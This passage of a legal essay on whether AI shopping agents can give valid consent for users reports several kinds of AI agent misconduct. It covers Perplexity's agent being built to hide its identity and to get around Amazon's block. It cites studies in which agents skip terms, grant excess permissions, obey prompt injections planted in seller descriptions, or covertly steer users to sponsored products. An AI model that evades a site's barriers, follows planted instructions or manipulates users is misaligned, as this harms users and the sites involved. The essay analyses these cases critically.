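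Section 14 also leaves the content of the contract to ordinary law, where the test is whether a reasonable user would have noticed the terms. That test suits software badly, because a program that reads a page's code can find a faint grey sentence as easily as a bright blue link. If courts treated users as having read whatever their agents read, the notice that failed to bind Austin Skaggs might bind a customer whose agent signed up for Grok. That customer would then have less protection than someone who signed up in person, although neither had seen the terms. It would be fairer to hold Ana to the ordinary terms of a booking but require her own attention for unusual ones.

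The EU's Consumer Rights Directive already does something like this for the pre-ticked insurance box. It requires a trader to get a consumer's express consent to any extra payment. If the trader instead relies on a default option that the consumer has to reject, the consumer can get the money back. Ana could therefore recover the price of the insurance, even if she still owed the fare.

### When the software makes a mistake

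Suppose Ana books a flight herself and types 11 seats instead of one. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual avoid the effect of such an error if the seller's software gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return anything she received, and not have benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this protection in its terms, but the protection usually doesn't apply if the seller showed her a confirmation page.

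The protection covers an individual's errors in dealing with someone else's software. If Ana gives her own agent the right number and it enters 11, the wording does not seem to cover her. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually gives relief for one party's mistake only in limited circumstances, such as when the other party had reason to know of it. A confirmation page is also less useful here, because the agent may confirm its own mistake.

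The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed surprising behaviour more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Like UETA, it prevents anyone from rejecting a contract merely because no human reviewed what the software did. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on the action if two conditions hold:

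1. The person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

If Ana's agent booked her brother into two seats on the same flight, the airline could reasonably be expected to realise there was a mistake. If the agent booked the wrong weekend, nothing would look odd, and Ana would probably have to pay. This division of the risk is sensible because the airline cannot detect the second mistake. It is harder to apply when the airline's software also handles the booking and no employee sees it. Courts would then have to decide which mistakes the airline should have designed its software to detect.

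### A tool or a representative

Human representatives can bind a principal only within their actual or apparent authority. Whether the same limit protects Ana depends on whether the law treats her agent as a representative or as a tool. American agency law treats programs as tools of the people who use them, because a program cannot have rights or obligations (Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*).

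*When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a European approach in which the software has no legal personality and only expresses someone's will. Under this approach, the software's click binds the user only within the authority she gave it or appeared to give it.

The difference matters if Ana's agent spends 700 euros instead of 600. If the agent is her tool, she has in effect spent the money herself, and her private limit is no defence. If the rules for representatives apply, she can point to the limit. The site's operator would answer that she gave the agent her login and card details, which made it appear authorised to spend any amount. The two approaches may then give the same result.

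They still leave a gap. Felix had to compensate Petra when he exceeded his authority, but an AI agent has no money, so the loss must fall on Ana, the site or the company that supplied the agent. Rida would let users pursue the supplier for breach of contract or, where there is damage, under the EU's product-liability rules, which now explicitly cover software. She also describes digital identity wallets under the EU's eIDAS 2 regulation, which could carry a statement that an agent may spend up to 100 euros for a named person. A site that could easily have checked such a statement but didn't would have a weak claim that it relied on appearances.

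Companies can try to assign responsibility in advance through their terms. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) announced terms, effective 9 October, that make users responsible for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". The clause covers more than contracts, since such a feature might also post something defamatory. The terms are between X and its users, so they cannot by themselves decide whether a shop may hold a user to a purchase the feature makes.

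The announcement also told users that they would accept the new terms by continuing to use X on or after that date. Suppose a user had scheduled an AI agent to post for her every morning and did not open X herself that week. If the agent's next post counted as continued use, the agent would have accepted a clause making her responsible for its actions. Section 14 would not let her object merely because no human reviewed the post. But she could still argue that X had not given her adequate notice, and that she had authorised the agent to write posts, not to accept new terms.

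### The GDPR's definition of consent

A contract can bind someone who never read it, but consent under European data-protection law requires more. The GDPR defines consent as "any freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the ...", expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The data subject is the person the data is about. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and an airline that needs a passport number to carry a passenger would normally rely on another. Consent matters most for optional uses such as advertising and tracking.

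An "indication of the data subject's wishes" has to come from her in some way. The definition does not mention representatives, but an agent can plausibly convey a decision that its user has already made. If Ana tells her agent to accept audience measurement on her newspaper's website and refuse advertising cookies, its click expresses her wishes. If the agent instead clicks "accept" because it infers from her browsing history that she would not mind, she has not consented, even if the inference is correct.

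In *Orange Romania* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered contracts in which a telephone company's sales staff had ticked a box stating that customers agreed to the storage of copies of their identity documents. The customers then signed the contracts, but the court held that such contracts did not show valid consent. Ana's agent, unlike the sales staff, is supposed to work for her and not for the company that wants her data. But the case shows that a company needs evidence of what the customer herself decided, even when the paperwork is complete.

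"Freely given" consent means that the user has a genuine choice and can refuse without suffering for it. An agent might help by opening a second page to find the "reject" button every time, which a person may tire of doing. But if its developer trained it only to finish tasks quickly, it may accept every consent banner it encounters. The user would then lose a choice she could have made herself.

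The word "specific" rules out the broadest instructions. A user who tells her agent to "accept whatever you need to" has not chosen any particular purpose. According to the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, "informed" requires her to know at least who wants to use her data and why. An agent that reads the whole privacy notice does not inform her unless it passes on the relevant parts or she already knew them when she gave her instruction. Meeting this requirement would be difficult on the websites described earlier that listed hundreds of companies.

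An "unambiguous" indication requires an active step, and the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that leaving a pre-ticked box alone is not enough. The step need not be a click on each website, because the recitals also give choosing technical settings as an example. Ana might therefore have taken the affirmative action when she set up her agent, with the agent's later click only passing on her choice.

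The GDPR also requires the website to be able to demonstrate that the user consented. An agent that followed a precise instruction and one that clicked just to clear the banner might produce identical clicks. A site that knows it is dealing with an agent but has no record of the instruction cannot tell which kind of click it received. It would need an even clearer record for health data and other sensitive categories, where consent must be explicit.

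On this reading, an AI agent can convey valid consent under the GDPR only if its user has already made a sufficiently specific and informed decision. That makes the GDPR much stricter than section 14, under which the user need not know the terms at all.

### Signals that refuse or agree

In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, accepted that people might consent through a simpler kind of automation, their browser settings. But the settings would have to meet the GDPR's ordinary conditions, for example by separating the purposes and naming the companies that would use the data. Few people could specify those purposes and companies in advance, so a setting that met the conditions would be much less convenient.

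The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to amend several digital laws, would give automated choices a firmer legal basis. Websites would have to let people give or refuse consent through machine-readable signals and respect those choices. Browser makers, except smaller companies, would have to provide the technical means. The proposal exempts media services. A site covered by the rules would have to accept a signal from Ana's browser, but a vague setting still would not count as valid consent, because the proposal keeps the existing conditions for consent.

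California has the opposite default. Companies covered by its privacy law may generally sell or share an adult's personal data until that person opts out, and they must treat a recognised browser signal, such as the Global Privacy Control, as an opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of, among other things, ignoring such signals. From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act requires browsers to offer a setting that sends the signal.

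California treats positive consent more cautiously. Its definition resembles the GDPR's but lists some people who may consent for a consumer. The list includes a legal guardian and someone with the consumer's power of attorney, but not software.

An agent can safely refuse optional tracking on a brief instruction, but needs a much more detailed one to accept it. A claim stands until its holder waives it, so a user who wants to keep all her claims does not need to know who is asking or why. She may lose a useful service by refusing everything, but she can usually reverse that decision. If she agrees to everything, she waives claims against companies she has never heard of, and withdrawing her agreement may not recover data they have already shared.

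### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Even if Ana has authorised every detail of a purchase, the shop may not want her agent there. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over such an agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop through the user's password-protected Amazon account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the store. The messages to Amazon go through the user's computer.

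Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user?*, 2026). Perplexity let the Assistant shop there anyway. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself as an AI agent, but Perplexity did not have it do so. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleges Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier within 24 hours. On 31 October, Amazon's letter *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) accused Perplexity of intruding covertly, and Amazon sued a few days later.

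Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California statute. The federal law prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It carries criminal penalties and also lets companies sue if their losses are large enough.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She accepted that the Assistant accessed customers' accounts with their permission but held that Perplexity probably also needed Amazon's permission. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

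Chesney's distinction between a user's consent and a platform's authorisation came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a rival social network that used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power Ventures needed authorisation from both the users and Facebook. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank, which can throw him out despite the friend's permission.

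The comparison shows that one person's consent cannot waive another's claim. Ana can let an agent see her order history, but she cannot waive any claims Amazon might have over its own computers. But the shotgun makes the bank's case unusually easy. If the visitor had brought only a shopping list, it would be less obvious that the bank could admit the friend but turn the visitor away.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

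At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key with which it entered Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. His colleague John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. On 4 August 2026 the court cancelled the injunction, becoming the first federal appeals court to apply the anti-hacking law to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

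Judge Milan Smith's opinion did not ask whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission. It held that Perplexity had probably not entered Amazon's computers at all, for roughly these reasons:

1. The federal law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and accessing a computer means entering its system.
2. "Whoever" refers to a person. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one that enters.
3. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but its servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's.
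4. The person who enters is therefore the user, with the Assistant's help.

Courts must also resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity enter their own accounts. The California claim would probably fail too, because that law also focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

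The judges also found that Amazon had not shown a serious threat of harm that money could not repair. They considered its evidence of security risks limited and its complaint that the Assistant might choose a worse product or price abstract. They thought customers would blame the Assistant for a bad choice. They concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

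The ruling is narrower than its result suggests. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' statement that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They assessed only whether Amazon was likely to succeed on the evidence so far, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. They did not overrule *Power Ventures*, so a company that does enter a website's computers may still need the website's permission as well as the user's.

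A company might count as entering if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Wu points out that AI agents increasingly run on their suppliers' computers, and gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. Ana could give the same instruction to two agents and get the same purchase, yet only one supplier might risk liability under the anti-hacking law. The ruling is a poor guide to consent because where the software runs does not change what she agreed to or what the shop refused.

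### Amazon's next steps

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports Amazon's argument that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and possibly destructive AI agents. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continued before Judge Chesney.

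On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove the judges were mistaken about how the Assistant communicates, the reasoning of the August ruling may no longer protect Perplexity.

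Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

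The wording of that message shifts attention from the AI company to the customer, whose earlier agreement to Amazon's conditions now counts against her decision to use an agent. She may have accepted those conditions years before such agents existed, so even if they bind her, they are weak evidence that she chose to give up the right to have software shop for her.

### Whether users have a right to send an agent

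Perplexity presents the dispute as one about users' freedom. According to CX Dive, the company complained that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" or to have an assistant act for you. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation that supported Perplexity in the appeal, argues that computer-crime laws should not penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. The EFF, a digital-rights group, also welcomed the ruling that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant.

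Wu develops this into a legal presumption that an AI company shares its user's right of access while its agent is carrying out her task. The presumption rests partly on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a database for a purpose his department prohibited had not broken the anti-hacking law, because he was entitled to enter the database. Wu argues that a shop's objection to an agent is similar, because the shop allows the customer to enter and objects only to how she does so.

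The presumption would end if the company supplying the agent used the customer's session for its own purposes. If Ana asks an agent to buy a suitcase, the company may process her account data to complete the purchase but may not enter her account to collect prices for its own business. This limit fits the ordinary idea of scope better than the Ninth Circuit's test, but it is harder to enforce because the shop never sees Ana's instruction. Wu replies that the shop can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain other evidence in a lawsuit, but this would be slow and expensive for a small shop.

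Evading a barrier is harder to defend. Wu regards Amazon's block as a rule, expressed in code, about which software customers may use, and thinks Perplexity still had its users' right of access after getting around it. That may be right under the anti-hacking law. But Amazon had refused repeatedly, so Perplexity could not claim to have reasonably mistaken its wishes. Perplexity's conduct was therefore permissible only if it did not need Amazon's permission.

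Amazon argues that companies that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part. It compares AI agents with food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which work with restaurants and airlines. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app runs its own marketplace, whereas Comet uses the customer's existing account, much as a personal assistant would. The comparison is more persuasive about openness, because a seller cannot investigate fraud or protect customers' passwords without knowing when it is dealing with software.

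Amazon's complaint about the shopping experience is a weaker reason to overrule customers. Amazon objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Some customers may want that. Software that ignores a countdown timer or a pre-selected subscription could protect them from the deceptive designs described earlier. If the agent chooses badly, the customer can stop using it. Wu also notes that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' websites.

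Eric Goldman, who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, finds no easy answer. If every website could make its objections legally binding, people might have to check whether they were allowed to visit each one. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and websites need some power to exclude hostile software. He compares the case with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. That precedent suggests Amazon might still win on other grounds.

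A reasonable compromise would require agents to identify themselves and allow websites to exclude them for reasons such as fraud, security or excessive traffic. Requiring identification alone would not protect users' choice, because a shop could block every agent that identified itself. Wanting customers to keep looking at its recommendations seems a much weaker reason for a shop to exclude an agent, particularly when the customer is allowed to use the site and has asked the agent to buy something the shop sells. Some people also depend on software to shop, for instance because they cannot see the page or use a mouse, and a general ban would harm them far more than others.

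The Ninth Circuit's ruling leaves customers exposed while this remains unsettled. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against the user if she is the one who enters the store. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who use AI agents against its rules, although Wu found no sign in the court record that it had done so to anyone using the Assistant.

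## Agents that are deceived or have divided loyalties

Suppose Ana tells her agent to book only a fare she can cancel. A travel site describes a non-refundable fare as refundable, and the agent buys it. Ana never saw the page, so the site has not lied to her, and the agent did its best to follow her instruction. Whether she has validly consented depends on whether deceiving her agent counts as deceiving her. Her consent is also in doubt if the company that supplies the agent earns money by steering her towards particular sellers, even if no seller misleads the agent.

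### Agents on deceptive websites

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave AI agents 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet, on websites that each contained a deceptive design. They generated 600 of the tasks and based the other 100 on saved copies of real websites. A trick succeeded if, for example, the agent ordered a vase the user had not asked for. On the generated tasks, the tricks worked on the six agents between 60 and 79 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people. When the researchers removed the tricks, the agents completed almost every task and never took the unwanted action.

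Claims about a product's popularity worked on people 18 per cent of the time and on agents 60 to 94 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller for extras slipped into an order, which worked on people 55 per cent of the time and on agents 50 to 86 per cent.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to trick. In one family of models, the tricks succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the smallest model and 73.7 per cent against the largest. However, in about half of its attempts the smallest model neither finished the task nor fell for the trick, so it may have avoided some tricks only because it was failing at the task anyway. An example involving Gemini 2.5 Flash is better evidence. When allowed only a little reasoning, the model dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing and bought a different air fryer. When allowed much more, it closed the pop-up but later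 treated it as a sign that the product was worthwhile, and bought the advertised one.

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found no such gap between agents and people. They inserted tricks into 55 live shopping, travel and media websites and tested five agents and 29 people on 313 tasks. The agents avoided 62 to 68 per cent of the tricks and the people avoided 67.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both did badly with pre-selected options, confusing wording and hidden fees. People avoided 44 per cent of the pre-selected options and agents avoided 13 to 37 per cent, but there were too few trials to establish a difference.

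People fell for about a third of the tricks in both studies, so the studies disagree mainly about agents. The choice of tricks may explain the disagreement. In *SusBench*, false popularity claims promoted offers the task did not require, such as a free trial, and agents ignored these claims more than 90% of the time. Some tasks in *DECEPTICON* asked for the "best" product, and an agent can mistake popularity for evidence of quality. An agent may therefore be easier to deceive when its user gives it a vague goal than when she names the product. Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so the exact rates may be out of date.

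### Persuading an agent to choose a seller

Sellers can also influence an agent without tricking it into an unwanted extra. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pages of eight products and asked them to buy one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

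Allouah and colleagues then had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by almost 24 points.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses used false credentials, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors. Others used prompt injection, planting instructions in their descriptions to try to make customers' agents obey the business instead of the customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attacks. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often led them to send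 all their payments to the dishonest business.

Even the resistant models favoured the first offer they received. In a test of offer order, agents accepted the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and the third hardly ever. A business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better price. Neither this study nor the one by Allouah and colleagues tested people on the same choices, so they do not show whether an agent shops worse than its user would.

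### Whether deceiving the agent deceives the user

There are at least three views of Ana's non-refundable fare. On the first, deceiving her agent counts as deceiving her. On the second, it counts only if the seller knew about the deception. On the third, she bears the risk because she chose to rely on a gullible agent.

The law on human representatives mostly supports treating a seller who deceives a user's agent as having deceived the user. If Petra tells Felix that a broken oven works and he buys it for Nora, Nora can generally cancel the contract, even though Petra has never spoken to her. Bromwich and Millum's argument about control gives a reason for this. Nora left the choice to Felix, so Petra controlled Nora's purchase by lying to him. The argument also applies to software, although it is doubtful that software believes anything, because a site that puts false information where Ana's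 agent will rely on it still controls what she buys.

Ana authorised only a refundable fare and the agent bought something else, so her case does not require a theory of manipulation. The theory matters when the purchase falls within her limits. Suppose a seller falsely claims that only one room is left, and this makes the agent book a hotel at an acceptable price. The booking matches Ana's instruction, but the seller has still taken control of a choice she gave to her agent.

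Under the American Law Institute's restatement of contract law, a buyer who justifiably relied on a seller's false statement can cancel if the statement was material, even if the seller believed it. This gives honest sellers, such as a shop that copies a manufacturer's false claim, less protection than they would have if validity depended on the seller's knowledge. The seller's knowledge matters more when an outsider deceives the buyer. If a guest books a hotel because of a stranger's false review, and the hotel neither knows nor has reason to know about the deception, the booking stands once the hotel has relied on the booking.

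That rule determines who should bear a loss, not whether Ana consented. Like the surgeon who did not know about the husband's threat, the hotel lacks valid consent but has done nothing wrong, so it may be fair to let it keep the payment. Personal data should be treated differently. If a stranger tricked Ana's agent into sharing her medical history, the company that received it should delete it on learning of the trick, even if the company did nothing wrong.

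The argument for making users bear the risk is that they choose their agents and benefit from them, while sellers cannot inspect them. But the law does not usually excuse a liar because his victim was careless. In *Redgrave v. Hurd*, an English case from 1881, a man bought a share in a solicitor's practice after the seller misstated its income. He could still cancel, even though the seller had offered to show him papers that would have revealed the truth. Users are also poorly placed to prevent the deception. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene and enough information to understand the situation, and Ana has neither while she is at work.

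Users can reasonably bear the risk when nobody has misled the agent. If Ana's agent accepts the first adequate offer or favours the top row of a page, she is in the same position as Nora when Felix chooses a mediocre oven. Users can also reasonably bear the risk when a seller truthfully rewrites a product description to appeal to agents, which is similar to the furniture salesman's careful wording. The seller has a weaker defence if it finds and uses a phrase that is meaningless to people but makes a model buy, because the phrase exploits a defect and gives the agent no reason to choose the product.

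Planted instructions are a more serious attack than lies. An agent that follows them is no longer acting on Ana's request, so the order resembles a forged signature more than a sale obtained by fraud. A seller who planted them can't claim that Ana agreed to anything. If an outsider planted them on an honest shop's page, Ana still hasn't consented, though the shop may argue that she should share the loss because the order appeared to come from her.

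Bribery raises the same issue even when no one lies to the representative. In *Panama and South Pacific Telegraph v. India Rubber* (1875), a company had hired a contractor to lay a telegraph cable, and the contractor secretly gave the company's engineer a profitable part of the work. An English court let the company withdraw from the contract and recover its money. The company did not have to bear the risk of having chosen a corruptible engineer, because the contractor had helped to corrupt him. An AI agent has no use for a bribe itself, but someone could bribe the company that runs it.

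### Providers that sellers pay

Providers have strong reasons to take sellers' money. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but only a little over 50 million consumer subscribers, and suggests that advertisements could help cover the cost. Some providers also run their own stores. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites Amazon's announcement of its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping. A provider could also have default partners, for instance by searching one hotel chain first unless the user objects.

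*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that secretly instructs its agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. A human representative who secretly favoured sellers in this way would breach the duty of loyalty. But *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational AI currently owes its users no such duty, so it could put an advertiser's interests ahead of a user's without telling the user.

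Courts may decide whether a provider owes its users a duty of loyalty by looking at what it has undertaken to do. In *Johnson v. FirstRand* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took commission from lenders owed the customers no such duty, because the dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars. The court still found one loan unfair, partly because the customer did not know about a very large commission or the dealer's ties to the lender. A company that advertises an agent as working for the user would find it harder to argue that, like the car dealers, it owes no duty of loyalty.

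Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how strongly an assistant can steer its user. They had 2,012 Americans who read e-books choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or an assistant based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

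| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Assistant told to promote them and hide its intention | 40.7% |

Chance could explain the difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions of the persuasive assistant. The assistants rarely invented facts. More often, they praised sponsored books at length, tailored their descriptions to the reader, and gave other books short descriptions with caveats. Since the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, the caveats did not reflect a general difference in quality. When the assistant hid its intention, only 15 per cent of participants reported noticing any bias.

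About two thirds of participants in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, so most had little at stake. Someone choosing a mortgage might resist persuasion more. But a real advertiser could promote products that already suited the customer, which should make persuading them easier.

### When disclosure is enough

The persuasive effect alone does not show that the labels failed, because a reader who knows that a book is sponsored may want it anyway, and then her consent is valid. But the labels identified only the sponsored books and did not disclose that the assistant was playing down the others. Participants who saw the labels correctly identified the promoted books only 35 per cent of the time on average, with those who noticed no bias scored as zero.

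Disclosure can make consent valid despite a conflict of interest if the user learns about the conflict before relying on the agent, understands how it affects the results, and can easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose an agent tells Ana that it searches only three hotel chains, each of which pays it 5 per cent. She can use it for those chains and look elsewhere for the rest. If she then accepts one of its hotels, her consent is as valid as that of a customer who walks into a shop that sells a single brand.

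A statement that the provider "may receive commission" is not adequate disclosure, because Ana cannot learn from it who pays or what changes as a result. Disclosure also fails if the agent's advice is labelled but still slanted, since she cannot correct for comparisons she never sees. A label on a seller's page does not help when the agent shops alone. The provider would have to tell her about the conflict when she authorises the agent, and again if its partners change.

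The agent itself should not persuade her to accept its conflict of interest. An assistant that can make a sponsored book attractive can also make its own commission sound attractive, so a fixed notice that the model cannot rewrite would be safer. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a stricter standard from human professions, under which representatives must disclose conflicts and eliminate them where possible. A provider could meet it by keeping commission data away from the model that compares products.

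Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a short request to the prompt eliminated the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, though this remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. This is encouraging for users who know to make the request, but providers should not make loyal advice depend on it.

Loyalty is also hard to test from outside. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns a representative's duties into events that researchers can check in an agent's records. In this test, an agent breaches loyalty if it accepts terms worse than its user's limit, and breaches confidentiality if it reveals that limit. An agent could pass the loyalty check even if it booked Ana a 590-euro weekend with a paying partner when an equally good one cost 450 euros. The test separately reports how far the agent's deals beat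 the limit, and comparing that result with the result for an agent that has no partners could reveal the steering.

The confidentiality test matters because an agent often knows what its user would pay. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set each customer's price. If Ana's agent told the travel site that she had 600 euros, she might approve the resulting price without knowing that her agent had helped raise it.

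### Agents that refuse by default

A loyal agent could protect consent better than its user can, because it can read every line of the terms and refuse without awkwardness. Refusal is the safer default, as it is with optional tracking.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested five agents in a mock shop that added unrequested items to the cart, such as a donation. When the agents had only a general warning about untrustworthy websites, every one that reached checkout went ahead with the extra item. When the researchers gave them a rule to check that the cart contained only what the user had asked for, the failure rate fell to between 11 and 27 per cent, depending on the model.

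GPT-5.1 completed 53 per cent of these tasks with the warning but only 9 per cent with the rule, because it usually stopped. GPT-4o completed slightly more than before, so the rule does not always reduce completion. GPT-5.1 sometimes removed the extra item and finished the purchase, which is what most users would want.

Another rule required the agents to check the total price. When the shop inflated it by 20 per cent, they still went ahead between 75 and 100 per cent of the time. Ordinary software of the kind AP2 uses can do this check reliably, so it makes little sense to leave it to a language model.

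Agents also do not always read what they accept. In one run that Cuvin and colleagues describe, the agent wrote in its reasoning that nobody reads terms and conditions, and pressed a button that let it skip them. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes a similar problem on phones, where agents grant more permissions than they should to finish a task. As with consent banners, the remedy is to reward agents for refusing unnecessary requests as well as for finishing tasks.

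No rule about carts or permissions would have protected Ana from the site that falsely called its fare refundable, because everything on the page matched her instruction. But if her agent had saved a copy of the page before paying, she would have proof of what the site promised and a good case for a refund.

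## How people and language models judge consent

If a travel site lies to Ana about a refundable fare, contract law usually lets her cancel, and most philosophers who write about consent would say she never validly agreed, though many other people would say she did. The popular view matters in court because juries sometimes decide whether a person consented. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) recounts that jurors at Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault asked for the legal definition of consent, but the judge gave them none and told them to decide what it meant to them. The popular view also matters for language models, which learn about consent largely from what people have written.

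### Consent despite a lie

Sommers gave American adults short stories in which one person lies to get another's agreement. In every story, the liar knows that the truth would be a deal-breaker. For example, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank is married but tells her he is not, and she agrees to sleep with him. Bromwich and Millum hold that consent is invalid in an almost identical case. Participants rated how much Ellen had consented, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much).

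Their average rating was 77. About a third gave the maximum, and only 12 per cent gave a rating below the midpoint. They did not excuse Frank, whose behaviour they rated 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Other lies produced similar results:

| What the liar hid | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Frank's marriage | 100 | 77 |
| That insurance would not cover a patient's ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
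| That police wanted to search a flat for guns, not drugs | 58 | 82 |
| That a brain-scan study was about sex differences in mathematics, not Alzheimer's disease | 51 | 73 |
| That a house had termites | 48 | 73 |
| That a sexual partner had HIV, which he then transmitted | 52 | 49 |

About half of the participants saw consent in the HIV story and half did not, a sharp split that the average does not show. Whether the woman caught the virus made no clear difference. Sommers repeated the first five stories with a nationally representative sample and again found that most people saw consent in each.

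### Refusals, threats and drink

Sommers tested whether participants meant only that Ellen had said yes, using a story about Sophia, who is about to have ankle surgery. Her surgeon offers to fix a bunion during the same operation, and she wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version he admits that it won't, she refuses, and he operates on the bunion anyway. In the other he lies and says it will, and she agrees. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved somewhat less punishment for the operation itself when he had lied than when she had refused, so they gave Sophia's "yes" some moral weight.

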